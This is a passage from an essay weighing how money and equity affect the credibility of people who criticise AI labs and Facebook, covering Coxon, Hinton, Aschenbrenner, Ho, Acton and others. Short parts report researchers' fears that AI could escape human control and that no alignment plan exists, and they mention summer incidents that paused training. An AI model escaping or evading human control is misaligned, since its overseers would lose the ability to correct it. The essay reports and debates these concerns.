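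### The timing and Anthropic's reply

The usual complaint about wealthy former employees, that they raise moral objections only after their shares have vested, can't apply to Coxon's time at Anthropic. It has some force for his time at OpenAI, where he stayed for more than two years and kept his equity. He denounced OpenAI only when he was leaving his next employer.

Coxon is more vulnerable to the question of why he joined Anthropic at all, since everyone in his field knew about the race and the fear of extinction in the spring of 2026. The July incidents are a reasonable answer, because they happened after he started, and people do change their minds about a job in the first few months. If he had been there for the money, he would have stayed until November.

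A wish for attention would explain the date better. Journalists were eager for news about Anthropic because it was close to listing, and Gizmodo reported that Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. He clearly planned the announcement. But someone who sincerely believed that humanity was in danger would also want as many people as possible to hear about it, so the planning is weak evidence of his motive.

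eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic told WIRED it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI, and pointed to its research into how models reach their decisions. Anthropic has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate the development and release of powerful models. Three months before the resignation, two of its leaders, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that the industry needed a "brake pedal", according to Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026).

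This overlaps with much of what Coxon wants. He and the company disagree about what to do before such rules exist. Anthropic keeps building, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise win, and Coxon doubts that it is sincere about slowing down.

One way to judge a company's sincerity, like a critic's, is by what it has given up. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, a real sacrifice for companies in a race. But both were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters it had begun training one on 28 August. The pauses are some evidence of good faith, though they fall far short of the slowdown Coxon has in mind.

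### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon's post that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. If Coxon's former colleagues had ignored the post, it might have soon been forgotten like earlier ones.

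Samuel Marks, who leads cognitive oversight at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By his account, developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and their methods can only "nudge" models towards better behaviour. A third employee, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune. Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes the replies as more shocking than the resignation.

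Newport's reaction makes sense. Coxon had claimed that people inside the laboratories believe AI could kill everyone, and senior people at one of them confirmed this under their own names. Two years earlier, all four serving OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter had done so anonymously. Hubinger and Marks also knew things that a newcomer in pre-training might not. Hubinger's remark about the lack of a plan is probably the most informative statement in the affair, because alignment is his job and he would know if there were one.

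Hubinger and Marks were in nearly the opposite financial position to Coxon. Like nearly all of Anthropic's staff, they were very probably about to become millionaires on paper, if they weren't already. They stood to lose money if what they wrote alarmed investors, and they could have lost unvested shares if the company had dismissed them.

The risk of being dismissed for a post like Hubinger's was probably small, since Anthropic's leaders had been saying similar things. If an employee has $10 million in unvested stock and sees a 2% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $200,000, less than half of what Coxon would have lost for certain on the hypothetical $4 million grant. If sceptics are right that warnings about AI's dangers make AI companies look more valuable, employees with shares also gain from those warnings. Coxon is more credible than they are on this point because he no longer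 had any Anthropic shares.

The three replies are also weaker as independent confirmation than they may appear, because the men worked for the same company, whose culture encourages this kind of worry, and were responding to a post that already said what they thought. However, in 2022, before the boom in AI valuations, the group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers. As Nolan recounts, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. Estimates like Hubinger's are therefore not confined to Anthropic's staff or to people with shares about to list.

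In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. They could not have been following Coxon, who resigned more than a month later. A company can't easily punish that many people, so each signer risked less than a lone critic does, and a single signature is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation. The number of signatures partly makes up for this by showing that the worry was common among people who had chosen to stay.

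But the signers did not endorse everything Coxon said. Someone can want a way to slow the whole industry down without thinking their own employer is behaving irresponsibly. A slowdown that applied to every company would also leave each in roughly the same competitive position, so an employee can comfortably ask for one.

Hubinger and Marks also stayed at Anthropic after Coxon resigned. An outsider can't tell whether they stayed because they thought they could reduce the danger, because they agreed that Anthropic should win the race, or because leaving would have cost them a great deal of money. People in that position may not be entirely sure themselves. Hubinger and Marks's agreement with Coxon supports his description of the danger much more than it supports his decision to resign.

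Employees who stay also keep some power that leavers lose. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe one case in which staff pressure worked. At Stanford, Coxon theorized that the laboratories talk about slowing down because they fear a mass exodus. If so, the threat to leave has already won some concessions, if only in words, and anyone who carries it out can no longer use it against that employer.

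## Hinton, Aschenbrenner and Ho: retirement and new ventures

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had been rich for a decade when he left Google in May 2023. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Andrew Ho left the company in July 2026. Both went straight into businesses that depended on what they were telling the public. Their finances are harder to interpret than Coxon's.

### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

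Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most modern AI. In 2013 Google bought the tiny company he had founded with two of his students, reportedly for $44 million. His share was reportedly 40%, or $17.6 million before tax. He then worked part-time at Google for ten years.

Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google in the New York Times on 1 May 2023. The same day, he wrote that he had not left in order to criticise Google. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company, and he added, "Google has acted very responsibly." He was also getting old for technical work and wanted to retire.

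Hinton's views changed before he left Google. He had long assumed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. By early 2023 he thought it might be much closer, partly because copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which human brains cannot do. In March, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

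Google had not kept Hinton from stating his main worry, but resigning let him state it more bluntly and at greater length. He also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that "they're more credible if I don't work for Google".

Waiting for money does not explain when Hinton left Google. He had been paid for his company years earlier, and he never needed a tender offer to sell vested shares because Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded. If he had been waiting to get rich, he could have left in 2017. But he also gave up little by leaving, since the job was part-time and he was at an age when most people have already retired. His knowledge of neural networks gives listeners good reason to take him seriously, and his resignation adds little to that.

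Some of Hinton's former colleagues thought he had used his independence too late. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google, complained in 2023 that Hinton had not supported people like Gebru when they were taking real risks. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, and that it was easier to speak after leaving. Whittaker's complaint about solidarity is fair, though it doesn't bear on whether machines will escape human control. It does show that financial security doesn't automatically lead an employee to speak out.

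Little is publicly known about what Hinton owned when he left Google. He was not among the directors and top executives whose shareholdings Alphabet must publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether he still held its stock when he praised the company. By 2021 he had invested in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, but the amount is not public. Shares in either company would give him a reason to speak well of the industry, which makes his warnings more credible and his praise of Google slightly less so. He was willing to revise that praise, though, and told CBS in 2025 that he was disappointed in Google for abandoning its promise to keep its AI out of weapons.

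### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear at the time what they were accused of leaking.

Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. He said that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

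Aschenbrenner believed the real reason he was fired was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a security incident, he sent it to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. He told Patel that when OpenAI fired him, it said the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned again. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*).

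Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether it was confidential and how much the memo counted against him, and neither has published records that would settle these questions. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had been undiplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He has an obvious interest in saying he lost his job for raising an alarm, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it.

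Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he had turned down equity worth "close to a million dollars" because he did not want to sign the exit agreement. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked units he already owned, Aschenbrenner was just short of his vesting cliff, so OpenAI was offering him something extra, and the deal was closer to ordinary severance. If his figure is right, he still turned down a large sum.

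Aschenbrenner's freedom to criticize OpenAI soon turned out to be worth far more than the equity. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AGI would arrive within a few years, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. Goldman reports that the speed made some former colleagues suspect he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI. If he already had the fund in mind when he refused to sign, he may have had a business motive as well as a moral one, since a promise not to disparage OpenAI would have made it awkward to comment on AI companies for a living.

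### A fund built on a forecast

The fund began by buying shares in listed companies likely to benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, while betting against industries that might fall behind. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had invested almost all his wealth in the fund. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saw this as Aschenbrenner backing his stated views with his own money. A former OpenAI governance researcher said some people who were very worried about AI thought Aschenbrenner had "sold out".

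Aschenbrenner's investments can be evidence that he believes his AI forecast and also give him a financial interest in others believing it. Suppose his fund buys a share for $100 because he expects it to reach $300 if AI advances as he predicts. If he is wrong, it will fall to $50. Having his own savings in the fund is good evidence that he believes the forecast. But once the fund owns the share, he gains whenever other people come to believe the forecast too. If they push the price to $150 within a year, he can sell at a profit long before anyone learns whether he was right.

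One essay does not usually move a large company's share price, but Aschenbrenner did gain some influence over investors. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and AI stocks fell, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Aschenbrenner benefits more directly when people who believe him invest in his own fund. Hedge funds commonly charge about 2% of assets a year plus a fifth of any profits. His fund's terms are not public, but at 2% a $1.5 billion fund would collect $30 million a year even if its investments made nothing.

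The best evidence that Aschenbrenner did not invent the forecast to sell his fund comes from OpenAI's complaint about him. He says he wrote the disputed document a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023. If so, he was already planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 well before he had a fund to promote. The fund may still have changed how readily he would abandon the forecast now.

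The fund's results since then show that investment returns are a poor measure of a prediction's quality. In July 2026 AI stocks fell, and banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral. The fund came close to collapse and sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies that it had more than quintupled in the first half. Aschenbrenner's view of AI was much the same in January and July, but someone who invested $1 million in January had about $1.9 million by the end of September, while someone who invested the same sum on 1 July had $350,000.

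Reports of the fund's peak size vary. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026), citing CNBC, put it at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), citing the Financial Times, put it at more than $20 billion. The higher figure may include assets that the fund bought with borrowed money. The second article, from 19 November, also gives the most recent estimate of the fund's size, more than $10 billion, including about $5 billion of Anthropic shares.

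Five days later Aschenbrenner told his investors, in a letter of more than 160 pages, to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He was not accepting new money at the time, so the letter was not an immediate sales pitch, but he was reportedly considering raising more in 2027. The letter also made a favourable case for Anthropic, his largest known holding. He has a personal tie to the company through his fiancée, Avital Balwit, who was chief of staff to its chief executive when Goldman profiled him. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported on their wedding plans in July.

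He profits if people expect AI companies to grow very fast, and would probably lose money if governments slowed them down, so readers should be most careful with his forecasts and his views on particular stocks. His financial interests cast less doubt on his complaint about OpenAI's security. He made it internally before he had a fund, and the fund initially avoided private companies such as Anthropic, so he was not then criticizing a rival to his own investment.

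### Ho's shares and his customers

Ho expects far less from the laboratories, and his business also suits his opinion. He resigned from OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months and announced that he was starting a company. It would sell data to AI laboratories for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Early the next morning he advised his former colleagues to sell shares in tender offers if they could. He thought OpenAI's valuation was unlikely to double after a listing and could plausibly halve.

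In an interview for Roytburg's *I'm just stuck* (2026), Ho said he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI had listed and its lock-up had ended. He had shares despite leaving so soon because OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff in late 2025. The company has now postponed its listing to 2027, so he faces a long wait.

Ho argued that cheap competitors, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, can copy much of what an expensive model does by training on its output. The leading laboratories must then spend more on each new model for an advantage that soon disappears, and they have so much debt that a small error in forecasting revenue could ruin them. Many investors accept the risk because they expect AI to start improving itself. Ho doubted it would, because he thought models were poor at choosing experiments and recognising which results matter. Models had improved fastest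 at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and he expected the next gains to come from messier work.

His new company plans to supply data for that work. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that he blames the models' uneven performance on a lack of training data and expects enormous spending to fix it. His shares and his business can therefore give him conflicting incentives, depending on the claim.

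| If people believe that | Ho's OpenAI shares | Ho's data company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratories are overvalued | Lose value | Has customers with less money to spend |
| Cheap rivals quickly catch up | Lose value | Could gain or lose, since rivals may buy data too, or simply copy |
| AI will not soon improve itself | Lose value | Gains, because laboratories still need outside help |
| Models lack data for work that needs judgement | Probably change little | Gains directly |

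His most widely noticed claim, that the laboratories are overvalued, goes against both of his interests, because it could cost him money on his shares and annoy the companies he hopes to sell to. But the loss would probably be small, since he would lose $7,000 if his posts lowered OpenAI's price by 1%. He also gained publicity, as hundreds of thousands of people heard of him in the week he launched a company. His explanation for the overvaluation suits him better, because it identifies a shortage that he intends to fill.

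Ho may have started the company because he already believed this, as Aschenbrenner probably did with his fund. There is less evidence that Ho's belief came first, since he announced the business and the criticism within a day of each other. The two men disagree about whether AI is about to transform its own research, and each has staked his livelihood on his answer, so at least one of them will be wrong despite his conviction.

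### Did long-serving staff wait for their shares?

Mills reported that Coxon had left before his Anthropic shares vested, and contrasted him with researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety "after years of work, and presumably after their stock vested". She linked this to an Axios report from June 2026 on departures from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She does not name the researchers or give their holdings, and her "presumably" shows that she assumed their stock had vested.

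The assumption is almost certainly right if it means that they had some vested shares, since anyone who has spent several years at Google on a normal stock package has some and can sell them on the open market. But it is probably wrong if it means that they had nothing left to lose, because their later grants would still have been vesting. After a few years, an employee who receives $400,000 of stock every year, with each grant vesting in four equal annual parts, always has at least $600,000 unvested.

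Owning vested shares does not show that someone waited for them to vest before speaking out. A researcher who becomes alarmed in her sixth year and resigns immediately will have years of vested stock, as will a colleague who became alarmed in her second year but said nothing until her shares vested. An outsider would need to know when each began to worry to tell them apart.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, resigned in 2024, around the time that other senior staff left. Sherwood News argued that they were rich and could easily raise money for their own companies, as Murati later did. Some had reportedly lost faith in OpenAI's mission, but all had been there since at least 2022 and had been able to sell shares in February 2024, when investors valued the company at $86 billion.

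This shows that they could afford to leave, but not that they delayed leaving until they could. Murati resigned in September, seven months after the sale, so it is hard to argue that she had been waiting for it. A cluster of resignations within weeks of a tender offer would be better evidence of waiting, especially if old messages showed that those who left had long been worried. Even then, they should be compared with colleagues who left in the same weeks without complaint, since people who have just become rich often quit for reasons unrelated to conscience.

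## Wealthy founders and executives who criticised Facebook

Facebook's stock market listing in 2012 made many of its early leaders rich enough never to work again, and for years hardly any of them criticised it in public. That changed after the 2016 American presidential election, during which Russian groups had spread disinformation on the platform. Between 2017 and 2019, at least four men who had made fortunes from Facebook said publicly that it was harmful.

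Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, told Axios at a cancer research event on 8 November 2017 that social networks work by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". He said their creators, including himself, Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom, "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway." He now called himself "something of a conscientious objector", though he still used his Facebook and Twitter accounts (Huddleston, 2017, *Sean Parker Wonders What Facebook Is ‘Doing to Our Children’s Brains’*). He also joked that billionaires like him would get better health care and live to 160.

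The same month, Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run Facebook's user growth, told an audience at Stanford's business school that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that he and his colleagues had created tools that were "ripping apart the social fabric of how society works". Few people noticed until The Verge, a technology site, published the remarks in December. Facebook then said that he had not been there for over six years and that it was "a very different company back then", according to Rappler. Executives also told him privately that they were disappointed, according to a Washington Post report that Dawn republished. Within days he wrote that he had not meant to criticise one company, "particularly one I love", and that Facebook was "a force for good in the world".

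Gizmodo found the retreat odd because Palihapitiya no longer had a stake in Facebook. He also had plenty of money. But he was a venture capitalist whose standing in Silicon Valley rested partly on his years at Facebook, and he may have been fond of his old colleagues. Selling all their shares doesn't free critics from such pressures.

Chris Hughes, who founded Facebook with Zuckerberg at Harvard, left in 2007 and later said he had made nearly half a billion dollars from it. In the New York Times on 9 May 2019, he called on the government to break up the company by undoing its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He wrote that he had sold his Facebook shares in 2012.

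| Critic | Left Facebook | Spoke out | Facebook shares when he spoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sean Parker | 2005 | November 2017 | Not public |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | 2011 | November 2017 | None |
| Chris Hughes | 2007 | May 2019 | None, sold in 2012 |
| Brian Acton | September 2017 | March 2018 | Not public, but he had given up about $850 million |

### Brian Acton's dispute with Facebook

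Brian Acton is the only one of the four known to have given up a large sum by leaving. He and Jan Koum founded WhatsApp, a messaging service without advertising, and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for about $22 billion. He left in September 2017 with about $850 million of his Facebook stock unvested, according to Fox Business' *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal*.

In February 2018 Acton put $50 million into a new foundation for Signal, a non-profit messaging app. A month later, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Acton then posted on Twitter, "It is time. #deletefacebook". *WhatsApp Co-Founder, Who Made Billions from Facebook, Says It’s Time to #DeleteFacebook* (Meyer, 2018) reported the post, by which time Facebook's share price had fallen by more than 11%.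 Acton did not explain himself until that September, in an interview with Forbes.

By Acton's account, he and Facebook disagreed over how WhatsApp should make money. According to Packt's summary, Facebook wanted to show targeted advertisements in Status, a feature for sharing updates, and to sell businesses tools for chatting with customers. Acton thought both plans broke a promise to users. According to BGR, he proposed instead that users get a large number of free messages and then pay perhaps a tenth of a penny for each additional one. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, told him that this wouldn't scale. Axios' *What they're saying* (2018) quotes his reply: "You mean it won't make as much money."

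Both were probably right. Facebook earned roughly $20 per user in 2017, nearly all of it from advertising. At a tenth of a penny per message, a WhatsApp user would have to send 20,000 paid messages a year, or 55 a day on top of the free ones, to bring in as much. Charging per message might well have covered WhatsApp's costs, but it could not have matched Facebook's revenue per user.

Acton's contract reportedly entitled him to all his stock at once if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without the founders' consent. He could have fought for the $850 million on that ground, and Facebook discussed a settlement with him. A non-disclosure agreement came up in the talks, and he left without the money. He therefore gave up a year's vesting and an uncertain legal claim, but he remained free to talk.

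### David Marcus's reply

David Marcus, who had run Facebook's Messenger, responded within hours of the interview in a post that Business Insider printed in full. He wrote that nobody at Facebook had asked him to write it, and that the events he remembered "differ greatly" from Acton's version. He said Zuckerberg had shielded the WhatsApp founders for years, even letting them have bigger desks and conference rooms that other staff couldn't use. According to Marcus, Zuckerberg had also defended WhatsApp's encryption in internal meetings and before the board, against colleagues who objected on safety grounds.

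Marcus accused Acton of bad faith over the business model. He said Acton had argued for charging businesses to message customers, was given the chance to build it, and "actively slow-played the execution". Marcus added that the paid messaging WhatsApp was by then introducing sounded much like Acton's metered plan.

That last comparison is weak, because Acton wanted to charge ordinary users, while WhatsApp was charging businesses to reach them. The accusation that Acton stalled is more plausible and fits his own story quite well, since a manager who thinks a plan betrays his users is unlikely to hurry it. Marcus's most quoted line was that attacking "the people and company that made you a billionaire" was "low-class". That may be a fair complaint about manners, but it doesn't affect whether Acton told the truth.

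Acton later testified under oath, and some of his evidence helped Facebook. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, took the company, now called Meta, to trial for buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors. Meta called Acton as a witness. According to *Facebook a 'good fit' for WhatsApp but disagreements existed* (May and Vasant, 2025), he said that Facebook had been a "good fit", that the price was fair, and that WhatsApp had "no ambition to build Facebook-like functionality". This testimony makes it unlikely that he was seeking revenge. NDTV reported that he also told the court he had assumed advertising was part of what Facebook was paying for, so its later demands can't have been a complete surprise to him.

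The FTC's expert in the Meta trial argued that Acton's refusal to accept advertising counted for little when WhatsApp lost about $138 million in 2013 (May, 2025, *WhatsApp’s founders must 'face reality,' US FTC expert says in Meta trial*). The expert was suggesting that an independent WhatsApp would eventually have had to accept advertising. Asked at Stanford in 2019 whether he could have declined to sell the company, Acton replied that "the answer is no", according to Trusted Reviews.

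### What $850 million meant to a billionaire

The sum Acton gave up is hundreds of times larger than the $2 million or so that Kokotajlo expected to lose at OpenAI. Measured against what each man owned, the order reverses. Sophos, a security company, put Acton's remaining fortune at $3.6 billion in September 2018. The share he gave up is the forgone sum divided by the forgone sum plus what he kept:

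$850 million ÷ ($850 million + $3,600 million) = 19%

Kokotajlo expected to lose at least 85%.

Acton probably gave up less than 19% of his potential fortune. PhoneArena's *WhatsApp founder, who got billions from Facebook, tells everyone to #deletefacebook* had put his wealth at $6.5 billion six months earlier, which would make the share 12%. TechRepublic's *Meta Accuses FTC Expert of Bias on Final Trial Day* puts the unvested stock at about $800 million. The United States also taxes stock as pay when it vests, and a Californian in the top bracket would have kept only about half. If the $3.6 billion was already after tax, Acton gave up about $425 million out of $4.03 billion, or 11%.

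The share of wealth a person gives up is a better guide to their sacrifice than the dollar amount, because money matters less to people the more of it they have. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about as much as the one before. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose 85% of his wealth, which amounts to 2.7 halvings, while Acton lost 19%, or 0.3 of a halving. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's loss would have hurt about nine times as much as Acton's.

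The hardship also depends on how much money is left. Someone who gives up $95,000 of the $500,000 they would have had also loses 19%, but they may need another job by the end of the year and may worry that employers will see them as a troublemaker, whereas Acton will never need another job. Someone left with more than a few tens of millions of dollars has to go without very little, so even the halving rule overstates their hardship.

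Still, many billionaires work hard to earn another $850 million, and very few give it up. Koum, who had much the same quarrel with Facebook, announced his departure in April 2018 but reportedly stayed on the payroll for some months while more of his stock vested. Acton's choice therefore distinguishes him from Koum, whose position was most like his own. It is good evidence that he found the work intolerable, but weaker evidence that he was devoted to privacy. If he had cared only about privacy, he could have stayed one more year and given Signal the entire $850 million, 17 times his first contribution. The foundation's accounts record his money as an interest-free loan, repayable in 2068.

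Acton had an interest in Signal's success when he told people to delete Facebook, which owned Signal's main rival, WhatsApp. But Signal is run by a non-profit, so he couldn't expect to profit from it, and his motive was closer to a campaigner's than an investor's.

### The prodigal tech bro

Maria Farrell, a writer who had long worked with digital rights groups, objected less to what such men said than to how warmly everyone received them. The title of her essay "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020) refers to the parable in which a young man wastes his inheritance and returns home destitute, and his father throws him a feast while the dutiful brother looks on. In Farrell's account, technology executives suddenly discover that their former employers are toxic and become experts on taming them, with book deals, think-tank money and TED talks, while campaigners who never took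 the companies' money get no such rewards.

Farrell's examples include Nighat Dad, who defends online freedom and privacy in Pakistan, Gus Hosein, who has worked on technology and human rights for over twenty years and runs Privacy International, and Bianca Wylie, who fought plans by Google's parent company for a district of Toronto. Farrell was glad that late converts had spoken, and conceded that they might do good. But she worried about moral hazard, where rewarding bad behaviour encourages more of it. People have little reason to refuse a job on principle if they can take it, get rich, and win more admiration for repenting than they would have earned by refusing.

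She also thought the converts skipped the stage of the prodigal son's story in which he starves in a pigsty and resolves to beg for work as a servant. She returned to that part of the story in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020). In her view, executives go straight from one position of authority to the next without admitting that they hurt anyone.

Acton doesn't quite fit this description. He lost no status and remained a billionaire, but he plainly confessed, "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit." The description also doesn't fit Tristan Harris, one of Farrell's examples, who had circulated a presentation about distracting design while he still worked at Google. It fits Palihapitiya much better, since he withdrew most of his remorse within the week.

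*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), an academic study of the movement that followed these scandals, supports Farrell's point that earlier critics went unheard. Scholars had long argued that technology often harms society, but the study describes their insights as "long ignored by most technologists and journalists" until the scandals mounted. This doesn't establish that the converts took the earlier critics' place, since reporters might have gone on ignoring Wylie even if Parker had kept quiet.

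In a 2018 Guardian essay, "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself", Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel criticised the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris runs, and the idea that kinder design would repair the damage. L. M. Sacasas, in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, quotes their view that bad design is a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that "a few billionaires" own and control the systems everyone depends on. They argued that critics who ignore ownership help the industry escape serious reform, and they wanted the public, workers or users to own such services. Sacasas thought they were almost certainly right that the industry absorbs its critics, but doubted that a publicly owned Facebook would necessarily be better for people.

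Wealth could therefore affect which remedies a critic proposes, as well as how sincere the critic seems. Parker and Palihapitiya are consistent with this, as neither offered much beyond personal abstinence. Palihapitiya admitted to the Stanford students that he had no good answer and had just given up social media himself, Gizmodo reported. David Nieborg, who studied such confessions with Tero Karppi, said in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Facebook confessions* that professional or social reasons prevent many people from leaving. But Hughes, who was at least as rich as most converts, wanted to break the company up, and Acton funded an alternative with no shareholders, so Farrell's claim that the prodigal "doesn't want structural change" is wrong about both.

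### What they knew from the inside

Defenders of the wealthy founders and executives who turned against Facebook usually point to their first-hand knowledge. In *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook "exploiting" human psychology* (2017), Mike Allen, the journalist who interviewed Parker, called his "I-was-there account" priceless. Founders have sat in meetings closed to campaigners, and they can pay lawyers if the company sues, which most lower-ranking Facebook staff cannot. The strength of this defence depends on whether they used their position to reveal anything.

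An outsider could have guessed that Facebook wanted advertising on WhatsApp, but Acton also revealed that Sandberg had turned down a metered version, and why. His most serious allegation was that Facebook had told him to assure European regulators that linking WhatsApp to its other services would be difficult, while it was exploring how to do so. The European Commission had established much of this sixteen months before his interview, when it found that automatic matching of accounts was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Acton added the claim that the company had coached him. The Commission's finding makes that claim easier to believe, and his wealth has very little effect on its credibility.

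Parker's claim was about intention, and only someone who had been present could make it. But he stopped being president in 2005, and Facebook didn't introduce the Like button, a standard example of the design he described, until 2009. He remained close to Zuckerberg, so he may have known what the designers were thinking, but he can't have known it as directly as Acton knew what Sandberg said to him. He was also speaking for Systrom, whose Instagram launched in 2010.

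Palihapitiya's work as head of growth could not have taught him that social media is destroying society, but researchers can test parts of that claim. Before the 2018 congressional elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to leave it for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier and less polarised about politics, and knew less about the news. These effects are real but fall far short of the destruction of society. A writer for the British magazine spiked complained in *No, Facebook isn’t ‘ripping society apart’* (2017) that repentant executives treat the public as helpless before their inventions. Such confessions are also somewhat vain, because a man who says his product broke society is claiming that it was extraordinarily powerful.

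Hughes offered mostly opinion. He had left before Facebook bought Instagram or WhatsApp, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and several campaign groups had called for a break-up before he did. His own contribution was his impression of Zuckerberg, who he said had talked of "domination" from the earliest days. Acton's sworn evidence is a much better guide than Hughes's opinion to whether WhatsApp would have become a competitor. It mostly suggested that WhatsApp would not have, though Acton accepted that an independent WhatsApp would have kept adding features. The judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

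### The cost of speaking late

If Facebook's creators consciously exploited their users, as Parker said, he knew it for about twelve years before he told anyone. If he only came to see it that way later, his silence is easier to excuse, but his claim is then an opinion formed in hindsight and his presence at the start matters much less. Palihapitiya's account falls between these two possibilities. SiliconANGLE's *Social media is ripping apart society, says former Facebook executive* (2017) reports that he thought he and his colleagues had suspected something in the "deep, deep recesses of our minds". He also said that he had not used social media for years, so he had been acting on his doubts privately for some time before he shared them.

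Facebook gained more than a billion users between his departure and his talk. Nobody knows how many people would have listened to him in 2011, when the public liked Facebook and journalists were less interested in such stories. But in December 2017 a former executive's criticism evidently drew a response that years of academic criticism had not. Three days after its first statement, Facebook published a long post conceding that passive scrolling is not associated with greater well-being, which the Washington Post described as perhaps the company's fullest admission of harm so far.

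Money doesn't explain very well why Hughes and Palihapitiya waited to criticise Facebook. Hughes waited seven years after selling his shares. The 2016 election may have changed their minds, and it certainly made criticism of Facebook more popular. Farrell suggested another reason when she discussed Ross Lajeunesse, a Google lobbyist who left in 2019 and wrote that the company had changed. She thought Google had merely begun to treat some insiders the way it had always treated outsiders.

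The harm from Acton's delay is easier to identify. The Commission said that Facebook's misleading answers made no difference to its approval of the merger, because it had also considered what would happen if the accounts could be matched. Correcting the record in 2014 would therefore probably not have stopped the sale. Acton had a better opportunity in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook and gave existing users 30 days to refuse some uses of their data. A public warning from one of its founders could have led many of them to refuse. Acton was still an employee, with even more stock left to vest, and he said nothing in public. He told people to delete Facebook about a year and a half after the chance to opt out had ended.

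## Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

The wealthy men who turned against Facebook mostly offered their own word as evidence. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had never been an executive there, left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents.

### Taking the documents

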